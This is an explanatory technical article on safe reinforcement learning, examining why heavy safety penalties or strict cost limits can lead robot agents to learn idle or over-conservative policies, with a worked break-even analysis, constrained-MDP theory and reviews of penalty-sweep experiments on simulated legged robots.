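# Freezing and inaction as learned responses to heavy penalties in safe reinforcement learning

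## What learned inaction is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries an action, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to keep the machine from harm, and its simplest method is to subtract points from the reward for events such as falls and collisions. If these penalties are large enough, the machine may learn to do nothing. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) rewarded a small four-legged robot in simulation for following a commanded velocity, and subtracted points for slipping feet, tilting, power loss and jerky joint movements. They observed that the robot may learn to stand still, because standing avoids several of these penalties at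 once.

An *idle policy* avoids penalties by not attempting the task. A robot following one may still move, for example by circling a safe spot or shuttling between a few safe positions. An idle policy is an extreme case of an *over-conservative policy*, which gives up more task reward than it must to meet its safety requirement. A delivery robot's policy is over-conservative if the robot takes a long detour around an obstacle that it could have passed with room to spare.

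### Policy, return and exploration

The program that chooses the actions is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define as a map from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the rewards collected along it add up to the *return*. Chance affects what happens in any one episode, so learning algorithms aim at the expected return, the average over many episodes that the same policy would produce:

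$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ an episode that it generates, and $r_t$ the reward at step *t*. Most researchers also discount, multiplying later rewards by a factor that shrinks with time. Discounting can favor inaction, because the reward for arriving somewhere comes at the end of the trip, while the penalties for moving begin with the first step.

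*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Many algorithms explore by adding random noise to the action the policy would otherwise choose. An agent learns only from what it has tried, so a robot that has never taken ten good steps in a row has no data on how much reward they bring. An *exploration bonus* is extra reward, or an optimistic estimate of value, that encourages the agent to try actions it has rarely taken.

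### Penalty, cost and cost limit

A *penalty* is a negative term that the designer adds to the task reward $r_t$, with a weight *w* fixed before training. If $c_t$ equals 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, the agent maximises the expected sum of $r_t - w\,c_t$. Because this sum combines safety and task performance, a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

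A *cost* is the same signal kept apart from the reward and added up in its own account. The designer no longer puts a price on an unsafe event but states how many are acceptable. That number is the *cost limit*, written *d*: the largest expected total cost per episode that the designer allows. A decision problem in which the agent maximises reward subject to one or more such limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for the field, and with a single limit it reads

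$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

With *d* = 10, for example, a policy may average ten unsafe steps per episode and no more.

Nothing in this formula forbids idleness. A robot that never leaves its starting place usually runs up no cost, so it satisfies any limit at all, and only the reward can make another policy preferable. (Usually, because some environments punish a parked robot too. The test suite that Ray and colleagues built contains moving objects called gremlins, and the robot has to keep out of their way.)

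### A fixed penalty and a Lagrange multiplier

*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the test suite, explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine at the start and does not change it. If the pay per trip is high, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In a CMDP, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is the *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ.

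In symbols, the algorithm looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \Big]$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost. The training loop alternates between two moves. It changes the policy so as to raise the whole expression, which means more reward and, in proportion to λ, less cost. Then it changes λ so as to lower the expression. When the policy's cost is above *d*, the bracket after λ is positive and the expression falls if λ grows, so λ goes up; when cost is below *d*, λ comes down, though never below zero. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a version in which λ moves on the slowest of three timescales, after the estimate of value and the policy itself.

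The argument for adjusting the penalty weight during training is that nobody knows the right value beforehand. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot tell which penalty will produce a desired level of safety without running the training. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes that a smooth penalty, such as one that grows with the square of the violation, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Designers who want the limit to hold therefore have reason to use large coefficients, but these make the learning signal noisier and can make the policy over-conservative.

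A policy trained with a multiplier can still learn inaction. At any one moment in training, a λ of 5 affects the policy exactly as a fixed penalty of 5 would. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ can fall again once the cost is below the limit, but only experiments can show whether it falls soon enough.

### Three reasons for standing still

An observer cannot tell why a robot is stationary just by watching it. There are at least three possible causes, and they require different fixes.

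*Inaction can be optimal for the objective as written.* If the penalties for moving add up to more than the reward for arriving, even for a robot that moves as well as physics permits, then standing still has the highest expected return of any policy. More training, more exploration or a better optimiser will only make the robot stand still more reliably. If the designer wanted the robot to walk, the reward is misspecified. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a milder case, in which a legged robot received its task reward only at the end of the episode but was penalised throughout, more heavily while walking, and it learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

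Whether a reward is misspecified depends on what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues remark that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, which does not mean their objective is wrong. If even the best available driving is too dangerous, staying parked is correct. The reward is wrong only when the people concerned would have preferred the car to attempt the drive.

*Inaction can be a local optimum.* A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would score higher. Inaction of this kind is a failure of learning, and the reward may be sound. The objective correctly ranks good walking above standing, but the agent never learns to walk well. Its first clumsy movements earn little but penalties, so each small change away from standing lowers the return, and the algorithm goes back to standing. The agent then gathers too little data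 about walking to improve at it. Knox and colleagues describe the driving version as a "conservative local optimum of not moving", in which the algorithm correctly learns that its *current* driving policy is too unsafe to be worth using but never acquires a better one.

In *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, Andersson and Doherty (2019) deliberately started a simulated robot near a bad local optimum among a few obstacles. The robot had the simplest possible dynamics, direct control of its velocity in a plane, and it lost points for distance from its goal and many more for collisions. When trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, it settled in the local optimum four times out of five, even with a large amount of exploration noise and a long planning horizon. It got stuck on the way to its goal rather than failing to set out, so it was not strictly idle, but the result shows that random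 noise is a weak remedy for this kind of trap.

In an essay on why deep reinforcement learning was so hard to get working, Irpan (2018) judged that poor local optima, where the learning is at fault, are much more common than clever exploitation of a badly written reward. This was one practitioner's impression of the methods of the time, and he was not writing about safety penalties in particular.

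A misspecified reward has to be rewritten, whereas a local optimum calls for a change in how the agent learns, with the final objective left alone. One such change is a *penalty curriculum*, a training schedule that starts with small penalties and raises them as the agent learns the task. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward is part of the task specification and should not change with the current policy's skill, but that a temporary weight on collisions may start low and rise to its true value. Permanently lowering the penalty will often get the robot moving in either case, but if the cause was a local optimum, it reduces safety unnecessarily. The *break-even penalty* is the penalty at which attempting the task and staying idle have the same expected return, and below it attempting the task has the higher return.

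*Stopping can be correct when the way is blocked.* Cruz-Maya (2020), in *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot*, considers a robot that cannot move without hitting someone because people are standing in its only path. In *OSCAR* (2026), a robot that meets a blocked passage estimates how long that kind of obstacle tends to stay, waits up to a computed threshold, and takes another route if the passage has not cleared by then. It aims to minimize the expected time to reach the goal. Clearing the passage is a good way to distinguish a blocked robot from an idle one, because only the blocked robot will then move on.

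Research on robot navigation describes a related difficulty called the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) defines it as the situation in which the robot's collision-avoidance module classifies every possible velocity as one that may lead to a collision. This classification is sometimes correct. When the module is too cautious, the robot halts needlessly, but it may not have learned to do so from a reward. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a planning robot that also halts, because each time it replans, doing nothing for one more tick rates slightly better than committing to either of two nearly equal routes. Not all reports of "freezing" are therefore evidence about heavy penalties.

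When every step carries a penalty, agents fail in the opposite way by learning to end the episode early. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent whose rewards are all negative.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

One can calculate the returns for staying idle, failing and succeeding from the reward function, and compare them without training an agent. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards, comparing a parked car, a car that crashes halfway and a car that arrives. The result is as certain as the figures used, and it shows which behavior has the highest return, but not whether a particular algorithm will learn that behavior.

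Showing that a penalty caused inaction requires a controlled experiment, in which the researcher changes only the penalty. In one simulated task, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies with massive constraint costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. The size of the penalty made the difference in that task, but the result doesn't show whether a coefficient of 5 made inaction optimal or just made the task unlearnable. Scoring a competent policy under the same coefficient would distinguish the two. Researchers often omit return, which would help with this kind of diagnosis. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers that mixed hints about good behaviour into the reward and found that only three reported return. Without it, it is hard to tell whether bad driving came from the reward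 or from imperfect optimisation.

The number of runs matters too, because a single idle agent may just be the result of an unlucky random seed. Irpan trained the same agent ten times on a simple pendulum task, changing only the seed, and three runs failed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues more generally that common practice in the field yields weak statistical evidence.

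Benchmarks run many algorithms through a fixed set of tasks and compare their scores. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), using a term from earlier work, calls this *competitive testing*. It identifies which algorithm did well but not why, so *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, recommends supplementing it with controlled experiments. An idle agent would score low on both cost and reward, but so would a slow or clumsy one. A second measure can help tell them apart. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a conventional planner had few collisions among pedestrians, but it also ran out of time very often, which showed that it had few collisions because it was not moving.

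An engineer's report shows that something happened on a real project, but it seldom includes a rate or a comparison run, and the stated cause is usually the engineer's own inference. Aractingi and colleagues write that their robot "may" learn to stand still, but do not report how often it did. They did compare training with and without a gradual increase in penalties, using three runs each, and the gradual version reached a higher final reward under the same full set of penalties. That result fits a local optimum better than a misspecified reward, although their curves show reward terms, not whether the robot was standing still.

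## Theory: when standing still is the best policy, and when it is best only for an unskilled agent

A problem with a single decision is enough to show most of what theory says about idle policies. In each episode a robot either stays idle, which pays 0, or attempts its task. A successful attempt pays R = 10. A failed attempt, which happens with probability *p*, costs a penalty P. The expected return of one attempt is therefore

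$$A = (1-p)R - pP$$

Attempting beats idling when A is above zero. Setting A to zero and solving for P gives the break-even penalty:

$$P^* = \frac{R(1-p)}{p}$$

The break-even penalty is the reward multiplied by the odds of success. Suppose the reward is 10. A novice that fails half its attempts has even odds, so its break-even penalty is 10. An expert that fails one attempt in fifty has odds of 49 to 1, so its break-even penalty is 490.

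| Penalty P | Expected return of an attempt, novice (p = 0.5) | Expected return of an attempt, expert (p = 0.02) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.5 | +9.7 | attempt, at either level of skill |
| 100 | −45 | +7.8 | idle for the novice, attempt for the expert |
| 1000 | −495 | −10.2 | idle, at either level of skill |

Suppose that 2% is the lowest failure rate the robot's body and sensors allow. At P = 1000, idling is then optimal for the objective as written. When P is between 10 and 490, an expert scores higher on average than an idle robot, but the robot does not start as an expert. To do better than idling on average, it must get its failure rate *p* below R/(R + P). At P = 100 that threshold is about 9%. At P = 1000 it is just under 1%, which this robot cannot reach.

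### How training leads a novice to idle

The table holds skill fixed, but a learning agent changes both how often it attempts the task and how well it performs. If it attempts the task with probability *q*, its expected return per episode is *q*A. At P = 100, an expert that always attempts the task earns 7.8, and an idle novice earns 0. If the novice attempts the task in one episode out of a hundred, it loses 0.45 points per episode on average. If its skill improves slightly while it stays idle, its return stays at 0 because it never uses the skill. Since no small change raises its return, the idle policy is a local optimum, and the novice can reach the expert's 7.8 only by going through a period in which attempts lose points.

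Many algorithms learn by *policy gradient*: they estimate how the expected return would change with each parameter of the policy, then move every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the return. Give the agent one parameter θ for its willingness to attempt the task, with *q* = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Differentiating *q*A with respect to θ gives

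$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)\,A$$

For a novice that attempts half its episodes, this comes to −11.25, a strong push towards idling. The matching slope for skill is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = -q\,(R+P)$$

or −110*q* at P = 100. Two processes therefore run against each other. While attempts are frequent, a heavy penalty gives the agent a strong signal to fail less often. But the same penalty makes attempts rarer, and the signal for skill shrinks in proportion to *q*. If *q* falls faster than skill improves, the agent stops learning the task while it is still bad at it.

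The gradient also shrinks toward zero as attempts become rare, even when the agent would gain by attempting more. With a step size of 0.01 and exact gradients, a novice whose skill stays at *p* = 0.5 goes from attempting half its episodes to attempting 1% of them in about 240 updates. If an engineer then gives it an expert's skill, attempts are worth +7.8 and the gradient favors more of them, but it measures only 0.08 at *q* = 0.01, against 1.95 at *q* = 0.5. Getting back to half the episodes takes about 1,400 updates from *q* = 0.01 and about 13,000 from *q* = 0.001.

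Real agents have to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, which makes the problem worse. At *q* = 0.001, about nine out of ten batches of 100 episodes contain no attempt. Every return in such a batch is 0, so the estimated gradient is also 0.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study the general version of this problem. Each action has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Under policy gradient, an action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. (*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) used the same formula.) In the worked example, an attempt has an advantage of (1 − *q*)A, and multiplying this by its probability, *q*, gives the gradient above.

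With three actions, a worse problem can arise, which Mei and Osband call self-trapping. Suppose the robot can idle for 0, make a careful attempt worth +7.8, or make a clumsy attempt worth −45, and it currently idles 98% of the time and makes each kind of attempt 1% of the time. The clumsy attempts lower the average to about −0.37, so idling is better than average. Idling's score rises more than four times as fast as the careful attempt's, even though the careful attempt is the best action. For a while, the robot becomes less likely to make careful attempts. In Mei and Osband's own example, with actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a bad starting point, ordinary policy gradient took more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

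Softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy if it has exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state. Mei and Osband object that the time this takes can grow exponentially. The worked example behaves this way. As long as skill stays at the novice's level, *q* falls roughly as one over the number of updates, so the total number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of training time. With one episode per update, the novice makes about 30 attempts in its first million episodes, half of them in the first thousand. If it needs a few hundred attempts to become competent, the guarantee of eventual success has no practical value. The guarantee also does not carry over to robots, because they use sampled gradients and neural networks that share parameters between states.

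Mei and Osband propose a modified gradient that gives less weight to worse-than-average actions once they have become rare. It escaped much faster in their illustration, but they also construct a case with shared parameters in which it can settle on a suboptimal policy. Their tests involved no safety costs. The more familiar remedies, such as an exploration bonus, change A itself. The bonus would have to exceed 45 points per attempt before the novice gained anything by trying.

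### The same example with a cost limit

Now remove the penalty and count each failure as a cost of 1, with a limit *d* on the expected cost per episode. An agent that attempts the task with probability *q* has an expected cost of *qp*, so the limit requires

$$q \le \frac{d}{p}$$

With *d* = 0.01, the expert may attempt half its episodes and earns 4.9 per episode on average. The novice may attempt one episode in fifty and earns 0.1. Once an agent's failure rate is *d* or lower, the limit no longer restricts it.

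The best policy for the expert is thus a coin toss between working and idling, which would seldom be optimal under a fixed penalty. To see what the Lagrange multiplier has to do to produce it, write out the expression that the algorithm optimises:

$$q(1-p)R - \lambda\,(qp - d) \;=\; q\,\big[(1-p)R - \lambda p\big] + \lambda d$$

The square bracket is the value of an attempt with λ in place of the penalty. If it is positive, the best *q* is 1, and if it is negative, the best *q* is 0. Only when it equals zero is an intermediate value such as *q* = 0.5 as good as any other. The optimal multiplier therefore makes the bracket zero:

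$$\lambda^* = \frac{R(1-p)}{p} = P^*$$

The optimal multiplier equals the break-even penalty, which is 490 for the expert. At λ = 489 the best response is to attempt every episode, which produces twice the permitted cost, and at λ = 491 it is to idle. At exactly 490 every *q* scores the same, so the multiplier alone does not select the coin toss. An algorithm can approximate the coin toss by letting λ fluctuate around 490, or by changing the policy gradually enough that *q* does not jump between the extremes.

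The correct multiplier also depends on skill. It is 10 for the novice and rises to 490 as the failure rate falls to 2%. A multiplier of 100 would be far too low for the expert, but it would make idling the novice's best policy.

Convergence theorems for multiplier methods do not rule out an idle policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* proves, under certain assumptions, that its algorithm converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. One of these assumptions is that reducing cost step by step always leads to a permitted policy. The paper illustrates this assumption with a robot whose average motor torque is limited. A policy that never applies torque is permitted and is a local minimum of cost, so an idle robot satisfies the theorem's conclusion.

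If the cost limit *d* is zero and *p* is above zero, then *d*/*p* is zero, and idling is the only permitted policy. Further training changes this only if it removes the risk completely. A robot that fails once in a million attempts is still not allowed to attempt its task. Every multiplier at or above the break-even penalty is then optimal, so nothing pushes λ back down once it has risen past that point.

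Sampling can hide the problem for a time. The expert has no failures in about 82% of ten-attempt batches, so it often appears to meet the limit. A zero limit makes sense only where the agent can avoid every counted event by acting well, because if some risk is unavoidable, no policy that attempts the task can meet the limit.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The example assumes that idling is free, that idling is safe, and that the robot makes one decision per episode.

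If the agent loses *b* points for idling, say for a late delivery, the break-even penalty rises to (R(1 − *p*) + *b*)/*p*. With *b* = 5 it is 20 for the novice and 740 for the expert. Rewards for simulated robots often lower the break-even penalty instead. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* describes the standard walking task for a simulated humanoid, in which the robot earns a bonus for staying alive. If the robot forfeits a bonus of *s* points when it falls, this has the same effect as adding *s* to the penalty, so the break-even penalty falls by *s*. A bonus of 5 lowers the expert's break-even penalty only from 490 to 485, but halves the novice's from 10 to 5.

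Idling may also be dangerous. Suppose an idle robot suffers the same failure with probability *p*₀, for instance because other objects run into it. The penalty then discourages attempts only to the extent that they add risk, and the break-even penalty becomes R(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *p*₀). With *p*₀ = 0.01, the expert's break-even penalty doubles to 980, while the novice's hardly changes. If an attempt is no riskier than staying put, no penalty makes idling the better choice. If the cost limit *d* is below *p*₀, idling itself breaks the limit, and the problem has no solution unless some other policy is safer.

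Real tasks involve many decisions, and small risks compound. Over 100 steps, a 0.02% chance of failure per step produces the expert's 2% overall, and a 0.7% chance produces about the novice's 50%. A beginner on a long task can therefore look competent at each step and still fail far too often for attempts to be worthwhile. The reward is harder to find on a long task, so a robot that continues with probability one half at each of ten steps completes the sequence only about once in a thousand tries. Discounting also lowers the break-even penalty, because it shrinks delayed rewards. At a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 3.7 at the start.

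An agent that makes more decisions also has more alternatives to idling. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* includes a simulated Mars rover that has to cross a grid of rocks. A crash ends the episode, and shorter routes pass more rocks. As the permitted crash probability falls, the rover has to learn a safer route. In such a task, a moderate increase in the penalty leads to a detour, and idling becomes optimal only when no route is worth its risk. The break-even formula still applies, but to the best route at each penalty instead of the single attempt.

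### Safe learning that starts from the idle policy

Theorists who study learning under strict safety limits consider the idle policy useful. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a *strictly safe* policy as one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. The assumption that such a policy exists is called Slater's condition, and *CSPO* also makes this assumption for its multiplier method. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) observes that practical applications usually meet the condition, because a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint is commonly available. In the worked example, idling has zero cost, so its margin equals the full limit, *d*.

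A learner that must respect the limit from its very first episode has to know a strictly safe policy in advance. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) explains that the opening rounds are the most critical because the learner has no information and so cannot identify a safe strategy. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) and *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) also require this knowledge in simpler problems with one decision per round. If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner does not know it, Stradi and colleagues can still keep the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts.

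S-OPS, their method for a known safe policy, shows how an agent can leave the idle policy without breaking the limit. Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between the safe policy and an exploratory one, setting the odds with a pessimistic estimate of the exploratory policy's cost. In the worked example, the agent at first assumes that every attempt will fail, so it makes an attempt with probability *d*, or one episode in a hundred at *d* = 0.01. As data come in, it replaces this assumption with a cautious estimate of the failure rate, and the probability of an attempt rises towards the *d*/*p* derived above.

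That probability never falls below *d*. Over a million episodes the agent makes at least 10,000 attempts on average, compared with about 30 for the policy-gradient novice. A positive cost limit therefore does not force an unskilled agent to stop learning. The policy-gradient novice stops because its algorithm lets exploration shrink to nothing, and S-OPS prevents this by reserving part of the permitted cost for attempts.

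In this literature, "zero violation" means only that, with high probability, the expected cost of every policy the agent runs stays within *d*. Accidents still happen, and an unskilled agent making an exploratory attempt fails as often as any other unskilled agent.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead runs the safe policy alone until it has measured that policy's cost precisely enough. Then, among the policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. The robot therefore idles at first by design, but only for a bounded time. For small margins *d*, the bound grows as one over the square of *d*, so reducing *d* from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100. The bound also grows with the size of the problem, including with the cube of the number of states. It is a worst-case bound for problems small enough to list every state,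 and it does not predict training times for a walking robot.

Some of this lost reward is unavoidable. Theorists measure it as *regret*, the total shortfall against the best permitted policy. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm which keeps its total violation small enough (growing more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes) must, on some problems, have regret that grows in proportion to one over the largest margin any policy can achieve. Their proof uses problems with one state and one constraint, much like the worked example, where the largest margin is *d*, so the unavoidable regret grows as the limit approaches zero. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend zero-violation learning to agents with several objectives, and their method also needs a known strictly safe policy. They warn that an agent which runs only policies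 it already knows to be safe may not collect enough data to find a good one.

A limit on average cost is not enough when a single failure would destroy the robot. Each action must then be safe by itself, so the agent can no longer offset a risky attempt with many quiet episodes. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, show that learning under such a rule is impossible without an initial set of safe actions. They also prove that if staying safe keeps interfering with learning which other actions are safe, no safe algorithm can bring its average loss down to zero. In the worked example, which is an extreme case, idling gives the agent no information about how an attempt would go, so it can never certify an attempt as safe and idles forever, even if attempts are harmless.

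To escape, the agent needs a way to use what it knows about safe states to judge those it hasn't tried. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume that safety changes from place to place at no more than a known rate. Their simulated rover starts in a region known to be safe, measures safety as it moves, and adds a neighbouring state to that region only if the pessimistic estimate of its safety is acceptable and the rover can get there and back. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no safety violations. However, the rover knew exactly where each move would take it, which a legged robot learning to walk does not.

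Small steps also need a margin. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits how far each update may move the policy's parameters, so that no update uses more than half the remaining margin. When the margin is zero, the permitted step is also zero. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows something related for agents that learn only from recorded data, namely that without a strictly safe policy, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation in general. At *d* = 0 no such policy exists, since no policy can have a cost below zero. A designer who knows independently that idling is harmless can always fall back on it, but this leaves the robot idle.

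## Experiments that vary the size of the penalty

Several research groups have trained the same agent on the same task at different penalty weights, while others have stated the expected result without testing it. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) wrote that low collision penalties can make an agent reckless and high ones can discourage exploration. They gave this as a reason for their method but did not vary the penalty or the reward in their own maze task, where a collision lost the agent 10 points and reaching the target earned it 10.

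The best-documented experiments that vary the penalty weight date from 2017 to 2021. Agents trained with newer algorithms might stop doing their tasks at different weights, but the reward functions would still give walking and standing the same scores.

### Penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on a simulated ant

*Constrained Policy Optimization* trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run around a large circle. With the ant at position (*x*, *y*) and moving with velocity *v*, the reward at each step was

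$$R = \frac{v\cdot(-y,\;x)}{1+\big|\,\lVert (x,y)\rVert-10\,\big|}$$

The numerator is positive for any counterclockwise movement about the center, and the denominator is smallest on a circle of radius 10. The safe area was a strip through the center that extended 3 units to either side, and every step outside it had a cost of 1. There were no physical walls, so the ant could learn where the strip ended only from the cost.

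The experiment compared fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50, all with the same learning algorithm. As mentioned earlier, the ant incurred massive costs at 1 and earned no reward at 5. A model trained alongside the policy predicted the probability that the ant would leave the strip within the next 20 steps, and the researchers applied the penalty to the sum of this prediction and the raw cost. An ant inside the strip could therefore still be penalized, especially if the prediction was poor.

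Earning nothing was probably not the best policy at a penalty of 5. According to the paper, the best path within the constraint follows the edges of the strip, but under the reward formula a much more cautious path also earns reward. An ant circling the center at a radius of 2 never leaves the strip, so its raw cost is zero, and it earns 2/9, or about 0.22 points per step, for each unit of speed. If it can hold that circle reliably, an accurate risk model will also predict almost no danger, and a penalty of 5 or even 50 will subtract almost nothing. This suggests a failure of learning but does not prove it, because nobody scored such an ant under the full penalty, and the paper's description does not distinguish an ant that stood still from one that moved around without earning reward.

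### A simulated Minitaur that pays for its power

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) reports a second sweep of penalty sizes, including the scores missing from the first. The team trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk without wasting power. Each leg had two motorised joints, and the rough ground changed with every 30-second episode. To prepare for a later transfer to real hardware, they added sensor noise, a 20-millisecond delay, random pushes, and random variation in mass, friction and battery voltage. The reward at each step was the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus its motor power in watts multiplied by a fixed weight. The robot also received a constant penalty whenever a leg struck its body.

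The experiment used penalty weights of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, with four random seeds for each weight and 100 test episodes per seed. At 0.003 the robot averaged 0.0 m/s. At 0.001 it averaged 1.25 m/s, roughly the speed of a robot that finishes the course before time runs out. The two smaller weights gave almost the same speed, so none of the four produced a moderate walk.

Bohez and colleagues then capped the reward, so that speed above a target earned nothing extra. With targets from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, the lighter penalty weights produced walking, usually faster than the target. At a weight of 0.003, the robot stood still at all five targets. It also stood still when they trained a single policy for the whole range and gave it the target speed as an input.

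The table shows whether standing was the best behaviour at a weight of 0.003. It scores three behaviours by the uncapped objective, which is speed minus weight times power. These scores are calculated from the paper's figures but do not appear in the paper. The researchers had also trained robots by another method, described below, and one of these walked at 0.55 m/s on 143 W.

| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Power (W) | Score at weight 0.001 | Score at weight 0.003 |
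|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.0 | 55 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Fast run | 1.25 | 775 | +0.47 | −1.08 |
| Moderate walk | 0.55 | 143 | +0.41 | +0.12 |

At a weight of 0.003, the moderate walk scores highest. Standing was therefore not optimal under the robot's objective, provided that the weight was applied to the reported watts. It is unclear from the paper whether the reported figure includes the penalty for leg collisions. If it does not, the walk still scores higher than standing unless collisions added the equivalent of more than 95 W on average.

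The same figures give a break-even weight of about 0.0017 for the fast run and about 0.0062 for the moderate walk. At a weight of 0.003, which lies between the two, a robot that can move only by running fast does better to stand still, while one that has learned the moderate walk does better to walk, much like the novice and the expert in the worked example above.

A robot that starts from standing also has to pass through gaits that score worse than standing before it reaches a better one. Bohez and colleagues' other method produced one slow walk that moved at 0.11 m/s and used 127 W. At a penalty weight of 0.003, that walk scores −0.27, which is worse than standing. The first steps of a robot learning to walk would presumably be even slower and less efficient, which would make standing a local optimum.

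With the capped reward, whether standing still is the best policy depends on the target speed. At a target of 0.5 m/s and a weight of 0.003, the moderate walk scores at most +0.07, against −0.18 for standing, so standing again looks like a failure of learning. At a target of 0.1 m/s, a walking robot can earn at most 0.1 points per step and would have to use less than about 69 W to beat standing. Every walking robot in the paper used more than that, so standing may well have been the best policy available. The speed in the sweep is zero in both conditions, probably for different reasons.

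### Making task performance the constraint

Bohez and colleagues' remedy was to stop treating speed as something the robot could trade for lower power. They required a minimum speed and told the algorithm to use as little power as possible while meeting it:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge \bar r$$

Here $J_r$ is the average speed, $J_c$ the average power, and $\bar r$ the required speed. Unlike an ordinary cost limit, a speed requirement above zero rules out an idle robot. With a Lagrange multiplier, the problem becomes

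$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[ \lambda\,\big(J_r(\pi) - \bar r\big) - J_c(\pi) \Big]$$

In this formula λ is the weight on the task, whereas in the usual formula it is the weight on cost. Dividing by λ shows that, for a given λ, the policy maximises $J_r - J_c/\lambda$, so 1/λ is the effective penalty weight on power.

At the start of training, the robot stands still, which violates the speed requirement. As long as it is too slow, λ rises and the effective penalty on power shrinks. On the figures above, the moderate walk scores higher than standing once λ exceeds about 160, and the wasteful fast run does too once λ exceeds about 580. The robot learns to move, at first using far more power. When it exceeds the required speed, λ falls and the effective penalty on power grows, so the robot learns to walk using less power and slows down towards the requirement.

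A very large λ can destabilise learning, because the values the policy tries to maximise become large and vary widely. Bohez and colleagues therefore rescaled the objective using weights that sum to one, with λ/(1 + λ) on the task and 1/(1 + λ) on power. They also started λ at its highest permitted value, so training began with almost all the weight on speed. This resembles a penalty curriculum, except that the penalty grows in response to the robot's measured performance rather than on a timetable.

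A single multiplier controls only the average speed. In a comparison at a required speed of 0.5 m/s, it made the robot swing widely during training between moving too slowly on little power and moving too fast on a lot, though training eventually converged. Bohez and colleagues obtained steadier results by using a neural network to set the multiplier λ according to the robot's current state. Each state then has its own requirement, so moving fast in some states cannot make up for standing still in others. The robot tracked the required speed more closely, used slightly less power, and generally needed smaller multipliers. Some states cannot meet the requirement, however. For example, a pendulum that has to swing upright cannot be upright while it is still swinging up, so the designer may have to set a different requirement for each state.

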